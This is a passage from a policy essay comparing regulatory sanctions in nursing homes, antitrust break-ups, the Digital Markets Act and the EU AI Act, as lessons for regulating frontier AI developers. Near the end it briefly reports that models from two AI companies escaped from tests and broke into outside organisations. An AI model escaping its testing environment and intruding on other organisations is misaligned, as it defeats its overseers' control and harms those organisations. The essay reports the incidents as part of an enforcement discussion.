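For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes and compared their answers with the homes' compliance, measured by both the managers' own accounts and official records. They found partial support for the idea that managers comply better when they expect inspectors to detect violations. Managers' beliefs about how likely or severe punishment would be did not predict compliance.

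*Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) tested the theory again, using repeated observations of 410 homes that inspectors visited between 1988 and 1990. According to *Procedural Justice* (1996), both studies found that managers' expected gains and losses did not generally explain compliance. Other papers from the project reported that homes improved more when inspectors treated managers as trustworthy. Homes also improved after what Braithwaite calls reintegrative shaming, in which an inspector condemns the violation but still treats the person responsible with respect.

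These results count against the simple deterrence condition and resemble the mining evidence, where inspections seemed to matter more than fines. But Australian regulators had few sanctions at the time and rarely used them. Managers may have ignored the threat of punishment because it was remote, in which case the studies show little about how they would respond to a threat they believed. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016) reviewed research on corporate crime more widely and concluded that a mixture of interventions would probably work best, much as responsive regulation proposes.

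The inspections themselves seem to have motivated managers. Braithwaite and colleagues report that 70 per cent of 405 directors of nursing said their first inspection under a programme introduced in 1987 had encouraged them to improve care, and 3 per cent said it had discouraged them. The directors were describing their own motives, but they had little reason to praise a programme that was inspecting them.

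Over time, Braithwaite and colleagues saw a different problem, which they call ritualism. A ritualistic home or regulator follows procedures but loses sight of their purpose. When regulators required the American home with the rats to write goals into each resident's care plan, its staff chose goals that were easy to meet, such as a resident smoking in her room only three days a week. An AI developer could likewise satisfy a requirement for safety targets by choosing easy ones.

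Regulators can be ritualistic too. In 1997, Australia replaced government inspections with accreditation by an agency that described itself as a promoter of quality, not a regulator. For 2004–05 the agency reported that 98.7 per cent of homes met every standard, but it counted homes that had failed an inspection and later corrected the problem as meeting the standards. Braithwaite and colleagues watched one inspection in which all three assessors privately agreed that they were worried about the poor care, then praised the home and reported no failures. When assessors did report failures, the agency's supervisors sometimes overruled them without explaining why.

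A regulator unwilling to close homes may be particularly prone to this, because recording a serious failure, unlike recording compliance, creates pressure to act.

### Riverside

The Riverside home, in an outer suburb of Melbourne, had 57 residents. On 16 January 2000, staff bathed them all in water containing a little kerosene to treat an outbreak of scabies, a skin disease. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Riverside Nursing Care Pty Ltd v Honourable Bronwyn Bishop* (2000), the home's records described blisters, rashes and other skin problems in 13 residents, and one resident who had been vomiting before the bath died a week later. The World Socialist Web Site's *Kerosene baths reveal systemic aged care crisis in Australia* (2000) reported that Riverside had failed 26 of 29 standards the year before, but the government had excused the failures and closed the file.

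On 22 February, the health department revoked the approval that entitled Riverside to public subsidies. It suspended the revocation on condition that the home appoint an administrator within 14 days, and Riverside agreed. An administrator might have replaced the management while the residents stayed. But when inspectors returned, they found residents still in severe danger. Of the 46 residents they reviewed, six were dehydrated and another nine may have been. Staff had failed to notice one woman's broken arm for a week. On 5 March, 12 days after its first decision, the department brought the revocation into force.

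The residents and their families had no notice, according to the World Socialist Web Site, which was fiercely critical of the government. Most residents had to move to a hospital 40 kilometres away in central Melbourne. Many of their relatives were old themselves and had no way to get there. Families and staff accused the government of putting the residents in further danger, though the court did not have to decide whether the move had harmed anybody.

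The official who closed Riverside knew that families feared a move. She considered keeping the residents where they were, but rejected the idea because no other provider had a developed proposal for doing so. Free beds were probably also scarce. Australian homes were 96.2 per cent full in 2003, and if that was also true in 2000, housing Riverside's 57 residents would have taken every empty bed in about 26 homes of its size. Without a replacement operator, the department had to choose between leaving people in danger and moving them all at once.

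The law let the department act quickly. It normally had to let a home see the allegations and reply before imposing a sanction, but not if officials were satisfied that residents faced an immediate and severe risk. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia refused Riverside permission to appeal, partly because the delay from a hearing could have endangered residents. Mine inspectors have a similar power to act first, but their orders end when the operator fixes the hazard. By the time Riverside first asked a court to suspend its closure, later in March, it had dismissed its staff and given up the building, so winning would not have allowed it to reopen at once.

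The owners of some adjoining retirement flats also stood to lose, because people had bought into the complex expecting a nursing home next door. The first judge held that the department did not have to consider their losses. A statute for AI developers would need to settle whether the regulator must consider losses to customers, since every customer of a suspended developer could argue that the regulator had ignored the cost to its business.

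### Closures after Riverside

Before Riverside, the government had never withdrawn a home's licence, according to the World Socialist Web Site. Closure stayed rare afterwards. Braithwaite and colleagues counted 12 homes under sanction in the 2005 financial year, out of about 3,000, and none of the sanctions was a revocation. *Nursing Home Closure* (2018), by the pensioners' group CPSA, described the Ritz as one of the very few homes the government had ever closed. The Ritz was a home for 148 people and had failed 30 of its 44 standards. CPSA's *Earle Haven and Bupa Eden* reported that Bupa's home at Eden later failed the same number of standards and was about to lose its accreditation, but Bupa insisted that the home would carry on as normal.

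Regulators were already cautious before Riverside, so it is hard to say how much of this caution came from it. Courts and tribunals gave them another reason to be cautious. In the case that led to the Federal Court of Australia's *Secretary, Department of Health and Ageing v Marnotta Pty Ltd*, a tribunal had set aside the department's revocation of a provider's approval.

The scandals did lead to some tougher enforcement. The government gave the accreditation agency more money, unannounced inspections increased, and the department began sending its own teams to the worst homes. Braithwaite and colleagues say nursing-home scandals helped end the careers of three successive ministers, including Bronwyn Bishop, who was in charge during the Riverside affair. A neglected resident with infected wounds is as visible as anyone harmed by a closure, so the public can blame ministers for inaction too.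 Concealing a safety test produces no such victim until the model does harm, so an AI regulator would have less public pressure behind it.

### Whether moving residents kills them

Moving frail people can do serious harm. The Australian Department of Health's *Inquiry into events at Earle Haven* (2019) reports that 69 residents had to leave Earle Haven, a retirement village in Queensland, without warning in July 2019. They had to leave because the people running it had abandoned it, not because the regulator had closed it. The Senior's *Human cost of Qld aged care home shutdown* describes residents who left without their dentures, walkers or hearing aids, and couples separated after more than 60 years together. One resident fell within seven minutes of reaching a new home, suffered bleeding around the brain, and died five weeks later.

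Cases like this do not show how many people would have died anyway. In July 2022, a home called Mountain View told its 20 residents to leave. AARP, an American organisation for older people, followed them and found that two died before they moved and ten of the other 18 died within six months of moving. But the group was tiny, and AARP had no comparison group of similar residents who stayed put. People in nursing homes often die within a year or two wherever they live, and those in a neglected home may be weaker than most.

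CUPE's *30 per cent mortality rate for former residents of Kelowna care home* cites a review of four decades of studies, which found that the risk of death was 1.99 to 3.76 times as high for people who moved. The health-care branch of CUPE, a Canadian union, commissioned the review while criticising the closure of a care home, so it had a reason to favour high estimates. Sicker residents may also be more likely to move, which could explain some of the difference.

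Even the lower figure would make closure hard to justify in most cases. If six of a home's 60 residents would ordinarily die within six months, and moving doubles the risk, closing the home would cause six more deaths. Leaving aside suffering and any deterrent effect on other homes, closure would be worthwhile only if the neglect would otherwise kill more than six people in that time. If careful preparation halved the extra risk, the threshold would fall to three. The regulator can therefore make closure a more practical option by preparing for it, though there may be no time to do so at a home as dangerous as Riverside.

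Some later closures allowed more time. Australia's regulator announced in May that on 26 September it would revoke the approval of the company running Della Dale, a Melbourne home with 19 residents (The Weekly Source, *Standalone Melbourne home Della Dale Aged Care has approval revoked*). Four months is long enough to find 19 places, but the residents spend that time in a home the regulator considers unfit. After another closure, a relative quoted by HelloCare (2026) asked why the authorities had not urgently changed the management instead, which Riverside's residents had also needed.

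Australia's new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025. Providers are now registered for specific categories of service for a fixed period, and existing providers were registered automatically. The Australian Department of Health's *Deemed registered providers* (2026) lists some registrations that end in October 2026 and others that last until April 2028. Expiry dates give the regulator a regular chance to refuse to renew a bad provider's registration, with time to plan for its residents. Separate categories could also make it easier to stop a provider from offering one service while letting it continue another. But neither change creates spare beds, and accreditation already expired every few years under the old law.

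### Refusing payment for new residents

Denying payment for new admissions costs the owner money but lets current residents stay. Regulators did this 82 times in six years to the 63 homes GAO reviewed, for an average of 45 days each time, compared with two terminations. In Australia, seven of the 12 homes under sanction in 2005 had both a ban on funding for new residents and an outside adviser. One of the 12 chose to close while its ban was still in place.

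Denying payment for new admissions takes effect slowly. If a home has 100 residents, all publicly funded, and four die or leave each month, a 45-day denial leaves six beds empty and reduces the home's income for the period by about 3 per cent. The home can then start filling the beds again. A developer that was adding customers quickly would lose far more from a comparable freeze on new customers.

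The penalty can still harm current residents, since a home with less income may cut staff. CMS can also refuse payment for every resident but seldom does, because that might leave too little money for their care.

The prospect of losing new business may influence managers more than the sanction itself. An Australian nurse told Braithwaite and colleagues that she worried about even one recorded failure, however easily corrected, because the department might then refuse to approve new beds. This is one person's remark, but an ambitious owner would feel that loss for years, whereas a typical American denial lasted only weeks.

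American homes that were denied payment for new residents usually corrected their violations. CMS did not withhold the sanction from a similar group of homes, so nobody can tell how many would have made the corrections anyway. The corrections often did not last. One Michigan home fell out of compliance nine times between 2000 and 2005, and CMS denied it payment for new residents eight of those times, for 602 days in total. The home still spent nearly half of the six years in violation, and it remained open in November 2006. CMS lifted each denial once the home had corrected its latest violations, so the owner could regain the income without complying for long.

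## Competition law: threatening to break up a firm that customers rely on

Search companies don't need a licence to operate, so a competition authority can't revoke one when a company breaks the law. Its strongest sanction is a structural remedy, which forces a company to sell part of its business or split into separate companies. A milder option is a conduct remedy, which orders the company to change specific practices, for example by sharing data with competitors or ending exclusive contracts.

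A break-up should be easier on customers than a revocation, because the service passes to a new owner instead of stopping. But outside merger cases, authorities seek break-ups only against companies with lasting market power, whose customers usually have no better alternative. Of the American government's best-known attempts since the 1970s, only the one against AT&T succeeded.

### The compliance trap

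Tough enforcement can fail for political reasons even when no customer depends on the offender. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) learned this under Allan Fels, its chairman until 2003. *The Fels Effect* describes how he used the media aggressively against businesses that broke competition and consumer law. Opinion was sharply divided, but Parker and Nielsen, who wrote the paper, argue that his admirers and critics each relied on a one-dimensional theory in which a regulator gets results either by conflict or by cooperation.

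Parker's *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006) examined the ACCC's campaign against cartels, in which competitors secretly fix prices or divide up customers. She argued that a skilful regulator can escape Coffee's deterrence trap, in which no fine a firm can afford is large enough to deter it, by condemning the conduct as morally wrong as well as imposing a fine. She reasoned that managers who would treat a fine as a business cost may still hate being treated as wrongdoers.

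Condemning an offence works only if there is political support for the view that it is seriously wrong, and Australia at the time lacked that support for cartels. Business offenders were therefore likely to find the moral message unfair or stigmatising, which tends to weaken their compliance in the long run. Large companies that think a regulator is illegitimate are also likely to lobby politicians to weaken it. Parker expects most regulators in this position to avoid conflict by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively. She calls this the compliance trap.

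Parker's evidence comes from one regulator and one kind of offence, so it is better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is. Political support can also change, as it did when Australia made cartel conduct a crime in 2009, three years after her article.

The trap would make a sanction politically riskier for an AI regulator, on top of any disruption the sanction caused. A developer with millions of satisfied users could also enlist more people to lobby for it than a cartel could. The regulator would run less risk if its first severe case concerned something most people already consider wrong, such as hiding failed safety tests, rather than a late filing or a disputed technical threshold.

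In 2004 and 2005, Parker and the Danish political scientist Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen also surveyed large Australian companies about their dealings with the ACCC, their opinions of it and their arrangements for obeying the law. They received answers from 999 companies, about 43 per cent of those they approached. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) pointed out that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. They separated a tit-for-tat version from one based on restorative justice, which relies more on dialogue and on repairing the harm. The distinction is useful because a regulator could punish and forgive at the right moments and still leave managers feeling badly treated.

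Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, questioned the assumption that higher sanctions automatically bring more compliance, which lay behind a steep rise in cartel penalties in Australia and elsewhere. That fits the results from mines and nursing homes. But cause and effect are hard to separate in the survey, since a company may resent the ACCC because officials treated it harshly, or officials may have treated it harshly because it was already hostile. The ACCC also had no general power to break companies up, so the survey cannot show how managers respond to that threat.

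### AT&T: a break-up along existing lines

AT&T once ran nearly all of the American telephone system, and the government tried twice to break it up. In the first lawsuit, filed in 1949, the government sought to separate the company from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for weapons work, pressed for leniency. In 1956 the government settled for a conduct order that made AT&T license its patents and stay out of most other industries.

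The second lawsuit, in 1974, accused AT&T of using its control of local telephone networks to keep competitors out of long-distance calls and equipment. In 1981 the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop the case because national defence depended on a single integrated network. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, refused. That September the judge, Harold Greene, declined to dismiss the case and made clear that the government's evidence was strong. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local companies, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

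Telephone service continued through the breakup of AT&T. The company's 22 local companies already had their own networks, staff and managers, and the settlement grouped them into seven regional ones. AT&T also had almost two years to prepare. Customers had to put up with separate bills and a confusing choice of long-distance carriers, but nobody had to find a new local telephone company. Judge Greene supervised the settlement until Congress replaced it in 1996.

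The Defense Department argued in both the 1950s and the 1980s that AT&T was too indispensable to break up, but the argument succeeded only the first time. Baxter's stubbornness explains some of the difference. It also helped that the break-up the government sought left each local network intact, and that it barely punished AT&T's shareholders, who received shares in all seven new companies. A sanction that redistributes assets without destroying them harms the public less than revocation does, but it also deters the owners less.

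### Microsoft: a break-up reversed on appeal

In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for its other software. The order never took effect. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it overturned the break-up because Jackson had held no proper hearing on the remedy, he had given secret interviews to reporters, and the court had upheld only part of his ruling against the company.

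The appeals court also made later break-ups harder. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Google search case recounts that the appeals court advised "great caution" and wanted clearer evidence that the illegal conduct had played a significant part in causing the monopoly. The appeals court observed that courts had avoided dissolving companies that operate as a single unit, apparently in part because of the "logistical difficulty". Microsoft was organised as one company, whereas AT&T's local companies had already been separate businesses.

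Microsoft changed its conduct while a break-up was still possible. In July, two weeks after the appeal ruling, it announced that computer makers could remove access to its web browser from the Windows desktop and menus, which it had previously fought to prevent. It may have conceded this as much because it had lost on the law as because it might be split. In September the Justice Department said that it would no longer seek a break-up, and in November the two sides settled on a conduct order, parts of which remained in force until 2011. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and had cost the company the market for phone software. That is a flattering explanation of a commercial failure, and even if it is correct, it doesn't show that the case made Microsoft more likely to obey the law.

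### Google search: the browser and the payments

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. It had paid phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers billions of dollars for contracts that made it the default search engine. The Justice Department and a group of states asked him to order the sale of Chrome, Google's web browser, whose default setting accounts for 20 per cent of American searches. Their economist estimated that a sale would shift about 7 per cent of the market from Google to its competitors.

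In September 2025, Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. The government had not shown that conduct remedies would fail without a sale, and he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to its illegal contracts rather than to the quality of its search engine. More than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the case concerned only the US market.

The judge then considered how a sale would affect users. Chrome depends on Google for account sign-in, data storage, security and automatic updates, and he doubted that a buyer could recreate these. He was "highly skeptical" that a sale could avoid "substantial product degradation", and called the idea "incredibly messy and highly risky". Because he had already found the legal case for a sale inadequate, it is unclear whether disruption to users would have been enough on its own for him to reject it. The Supreme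 Court cases he cites hold that a company's own economic hardship, however severe, does not excuse it from a necessary break-up, but they give less guidance on hardship for its customers.

Disruption counted for more in Mehta's decision on a milder remedy, the government's proposal to ban Google from paying for placement at all. He found that a ban would almost certainly cause substantial and "in some cases, crippling" harm to the companies receiving the money, to related markets and to consumers. Those companies had come to depend on payments made under the same contracts that kept Google's competitors out. A frontier developer could gain similar protection from enforcement by paying hospitals' software suppliers to build in its model, or by funding the start-ups that use it. A regulator measuring dependence should therefore count those who depend on a developer's money as well as those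 who use its product.

Mehta instead banned exclusive contracts, limited default agreements to one year at a time, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. A technical committee is to help enforce the order, which lasts six years.

The government had also proposed something close to the top step of an enforcement pyramid. If competition had not substantially increased after five years, Google would have had to sell Android, its phone operating system, unless it could show that owning Android had not significantly contributed to the failure. Supporters saw this as a way to discourage Google from evading the rest of the order. Mehta rejected it, partly for the same legal reasons he had refused to order the sale of Chrome, and partly because the government had offered no proof that a sale was feasible and no evidence of how the threat itself would affect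 the market. The government's own economist thought that the proposal "seemed to go too far". A regulator that wants a conditional threat to survive in court will have to gather evidence that it is feasible when it makes the threat, years before it might need to carry it out.

American courts can escalate later without such a clause, though slowly. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider stronger measures against United Shoe Machinery, a maker of shoe factory equipment, because the original judgment had not restored competition after ten years, which is longer than frontier AI models have been on the market.

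Google said during the case that it had already removed the contract terms that the judge had found exclusionary. The threat of losing Chrome may have encouraged this, but the 2024 ruling alone would have done so too, since Google could expect a ban on those terms anyway. The judge thought ending the exclusivity was not enough, because it would not restore competition that had been absent for more than a decade.

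Both sides appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026 and asked for a pause in some of the remedies (Mulholland's *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026), written for the company). The government followed in February (Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026)). In its July brief, it argues that Mehta made one legal error by refusing the payment ban without deciding whether an effective remedy needed one (MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026)). Economic Liberties, an advocacy group that supports the government, says the appeal also seeks the sale of Chrome (*Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even a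 hearing on that date would come more than six years after the government sued.

### Google's advertising exchange: no buyer and a long appeal

A second judge, Leonie Brinkema in Virginia, ruled in April 2025 that Google had also broken the law in online advertising. Google owns DFP, the software that many websites use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, an exchange that auctions the space. She found that Google had illegally tied the two together and written auction rules that favoured its own business. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX and, in time, separate DFP as well.

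On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to order any structural remedy against Google (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Montoya (2026), who wanted a break-up, sets out the judge's reasoning in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Brinkema thought that selling AdX would be too complex, and that sharing data and opening Google's tools to competing products would achieve the same result. She was anxious not to disrupt the market, and thought that AI might threaten the growth of this kind of advertising anyway. She also criticised the government for having no buyer. Companies interested in AdX had testified, but none could commit before examining the business.

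It would be even harder to find a buyer for a frontier AI developer. Few companies could afford one or supply the computing power it needs, and most of those already compete with it or supply it. Brinkema remarked during the trial that a sale of AdX to Microsoft would need its own antitrust review, according to Digiday.

She was also concerned about time. At closing arguments she noted that conduct remedies "could go forward whether there is an appeal pending or not", whereas a sale would be harder to enforce during an appeal (Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire*). A penalty that begins after years of appeals does little to deter a company that discounts the future. A judge who wants a remedy to take effect soon therefore has a reason to choose the milder order, even if she thinks the stronger one would eventually work better.

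Website publishers were the main victims of the monopoly, but they disagreed about whether Google's advertising business should be split up. Some wanted a split. Digiday found that others had dreaded years of disruption and were relieved, and that many had never believed a sale was realistic. A regulator cannot assume that the people a company has harmed will support the harshest penalty.

The threat of a sale seems to have led Google to make concessions. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Google's executives repeatedly offered new commitments from the witness stand, and that the company improved its proposal again after the trial. Google promised that its tool for advertisers would not discriminate in bidding, and agreed to disclose how its auctions work and to let the order cover more kinds of advertising. The department had just lost its main request and wanted to present the result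 as a victory. But the timing supports its account, because each concession helped Google argue that a sale was unnecessary. Google argued in its closing brief that the government's own economist had accepted that well-crafted and well-enforced conduct remedies would make a sale unnecessary.

The doubtful part of that proposition is enforcement. The Current reported a government lawyer's warning that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way". Montoya adds that Brinkema gave little weight to evidence that Google had replaced abandoned tactics with new ones and had violated remedies ordered in other countries. Brinkema limited the order to six years instead of the 15 the government wanted and rejected almost all of the government's proposed provisions against retaliation, though a monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance.

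The Justice Department left open the possibility of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025 and, unlike the US court, has taken the view that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem (Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). The Commission has not forced a sale either.

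Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three American attempts to break up large technology companies, all of which failed, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. In the third, a judge refused in November 2025 to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta because he did not think Meta had a monopoly, so the case does not show how courts weigh the disruption a breakup would cause.

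### The Digital Markets Act

European legislators tried to avoid such long cases by writing the steps into a statute. The Digital Markets Act has applied since 2023 to gatekeepers, large companies that control services such as app stores, search engines and social networks. The Act lists what gatekeepers must and must not do, so the European Commission does not have to prove in each case that a practice harms competition.

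| Step | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Spell out what the company must do to comply | None; the Commission aims to finish within six months |
| Fine | Up to 10% of worldwide annual revenue | A breach |
| Daily penalty | Up to 5% of average daily revenue | The company still fails to comply |
| Higher fine | Up to 20% of worldwide annual revenue | A similar breach in the same service within eight years |
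| Structural or conduct remedy | Order a sale, or ban acquisitions for a time | Systematic breaches: at least three decisions in eight years, and a position as strong as before |

This is close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Specification takes the place of persuasion, and it suits rules whose practical meaning is unclear. In March 2025 the Commission used it to tell Apple how to make iPhones work with other companies' watches and headphones, without fining Apple. Unlike the American mining law, the statute also sets the number of breaches required before the regulator can move toward the top step. But the Commission can order a sale only after proving three breaches and holding a further investigation, so a company's first two breaches carry no risk of a forced sale.

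The Commission issued its first fines on 23 April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making European users choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk daily penalties.

The fines were roughly 0.15 per cent of each company's 2024 revenue, against a legal maximum of 10 per cent. The deadline was a more serious threat than the fine, because at the maximum daily rate either company would have paid the same amount again within 11 days of missing it.

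Apple waited until the deadline to change its European terms. Developers could now advertise and link to outside offers, but Apple replaced the old restriction with a complicated set of fees that still gave it a share of those sales. It also challenged the fine in court. Meta had introduced a free option with less personalised advertising in November 2024, during the investigation, and the Commission spent much of 2025 warning that this might not be enough. In December 2025 Meta agreed to give users a clearer choice from the following month. The Commission had not imposed daily penalties on either company by then. The threat of them evidently led both companies to make changes, though it is hard to say how much Apple's were worth to developers.

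A company can also threaten a regulator by withholding products. Apple delayed several iPhone features in Europe, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and in September 2025 called for the Act's repeal. Customers who miss a feature may blame the regulator, and the company can choose which features to delay. A frontier developer could likewise release its best model everywhere except in the country that had fined it.

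### Trade retaliation

The companies' home government also intervened. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. The White House called the April fines economic extortion. In August Trump threatened further tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital rules he disliked. In December his trade officials named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral.

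The Commission maintained throughout that trade had no influence on its decisions, but their timing gives reason to doubt this. It had planned to decide the Apple and Meta cases by the end of March and announced its decisions in late April, during a pause in American tariff increases. The low fines in those cases could reflect American pressure or, as officials said, the novelty of the law. In September the European trade commissioner reportedly held up the €2.95 billion fine on Google for several days. The Commission then imposed it, and Trump threatened a formal trade investigation the same day. On this evidence, American pressure slowed enforcement and perhaps softened it, but did not stop it.

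Retaliation of this kind makes a sanction politically harder to impose, an effect that no measure of dependence would capture. The tariffs would fall on European car makers or wine growers, who may never use the product in question and would not be helped by shorter switching times. The threat of retaliation also gives a foreign developer some protection against even a modest fine, which disrupts no customer. Most governments that want to regulate frontier AI, including those applying the EU AI Act, should expect this problem because they will be dealing mainly with American and Chinese companies. Governments that act together would be harder to punish one by one.

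### Daily penalties and supervised orders

The sanctions authorities actually used left the service running, and the best evidence that such sanctions can eventually make a reluctant company comply comes from an earlier European case. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. When Microsoft stalled, the Commission fined it €280.5 million in July 2006, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days, and threatened to double the daily rate. Microsoft did not comply until October 2007, a month after losing its main court case. The Commission later fined it a further €899 million for the delay, but a court reduced this to €860 million.

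Daily penalties therefore took a long time to work, and the court defeat may have finally settled the matter. But the Commission could keep imposing them because they did not harm Windows users. Daily penalties also remove the advantage of delay, provided the daily rate exceeds what the company earns each day from the breach. They suit a developer that refuses to hand over test results, but are much less useful against one that hid its results last year and has already benefited, because there is no continuing breach to end.

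A supervised conduct order can work faster once a judge finds that the firm has disobeyed it. In 2021 an American judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to payment methods outside its App Store. Apple allowed this from 2024 but charged a commission of up to 27 per cent on the resulting sales. On 30 April 2025 she found that Apple had deliberately disobeyed her, banned the commission at once, and referred the company to prosecutors. Apple changed its American rules within days, while a European fine imposed a week before her ruling for much the same practice had not yet changed its conduct there. The American order took longer to reach this point, but by then the judge knew the company's methods and could act without starting a new case. An appeals court later upheld the contempt finding but reopened the question of whether Apple could charge any commission.

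That knowledge is hard to acquire. Over a year after Mehta's decision, Google was still complaining that the government wanted measures beyond what he had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. An AI regulator supervising a developer's testing would need engineers who could tell when the developer had followed the wording of an order but not its purpose. Conduct orders also let the company keep what it gained from its misconduct. The states appealing Mehta's ruling object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). A developer that got ahead of its competitors by concealing a test result would likewise keep its lead.

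### Whether a rare break-up still deters

Defenders of the break-up can reply that the threat of one can influence a firm without being carried out. AT&T's managers accepted a break-up before the judge ruled, and the threat of one led Google's managers to make offers from the witness stand.

A rough calculation suggests that the threat of a break-up influences a company more after the government sues than before a breach. Suppose a company would lose $50 billion from a break-up and can gain $2 billion from a breach. The threat deters it if the chance of a break-up is above 4 per cent. Of the five attempts in the AT&T, Microsoft, Meta and two Google cases, one succeeded, or 20 per cent. If the government seeks a break-up after only one such breach in ten, the chance is 2 per cent when the company decides whether to break the law, which is too low to deter it. Once the government has sued,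 the chance is 20 per cent, and the company has a strong reason to offer concessions. Five cases over half a century cannot support a precise estimate, and the recent ones would justify a lower figure. But the pattern fits the companies' behaviour, since they made concessions late, when a judge was already considering the remedy and they had benefited from the breach for years.

A threat that wins only a late concession may be good enough for competition law, because the concession can still open a market. It is worth much less where a breach could cause irreversible harm before a case reaches court. An AI regulator could bring the threat forward by establishing, when it grants a licence, which parts of a developer could operate separately and who might run them. AT&T's local companies could survive on their own because they had been run as separate businesses for decades. Chrome could not,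 and Google had already spent years building it into its other products by the time anyone asked Judge Mehta to separate it.

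## Choosing the sanctions between a warning and revocation

Mine inspectors, nursing-home regulators and competition authorities all came to rely on sanctions that let the business keep operating. Regulators of frontier AI have few such sanctions so far. They can mostly ask a developer for information, fine it or take a model off the market.

### European powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a range of powers over companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement.

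| Power | What the Commission can do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | 91 |
| Evaluation | Test a model, or have independent experts test it | 92 |
| Compliance measure | Tell the company to meet its duties under the Act | 93 |
| Mitigation measure | Tell the company to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed | 93 |
| Market measure | Tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 |
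| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting any measure, so the lower part of the pyramid is fairly complete.

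The AI Act's top sanction, withdrawal of a model, is weaker than it looks. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a company withdraw a model, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists ignoring such a request among the grounds for a fine. A company that refused would therefore face another fine of at most 3 per cent. Unlike the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no daily penalty for model suppliers. Few large companies would openly defy a withdrawal request, but one whose model earned much more than the fine might contest the request for years.

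The power to "restrict" a model's availability is more promising. It seems broad enough to cover a partial stop, such as a ban on signing up new customers, though the Commission has not yet tried this and a court might read "restrict" more narrowly.

So far the Commission has used only the lowest step, the formal request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, with extra questions for suppliers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters a week later.

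The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn, after models from both companies escaped from tests and broke into outside organisations during the summer. The companies had volunteered documents about this, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

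The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk. If the exemption does apply, European regulators would have the least power before a model's release, when stopping it would harm the public least.

Fines may also come too late to matter. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would normally give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years. This gives a slow regulator more time to catch an evasive company, but a fine in 2036 is a weak threat to a developer racing its competitors.

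### American powers

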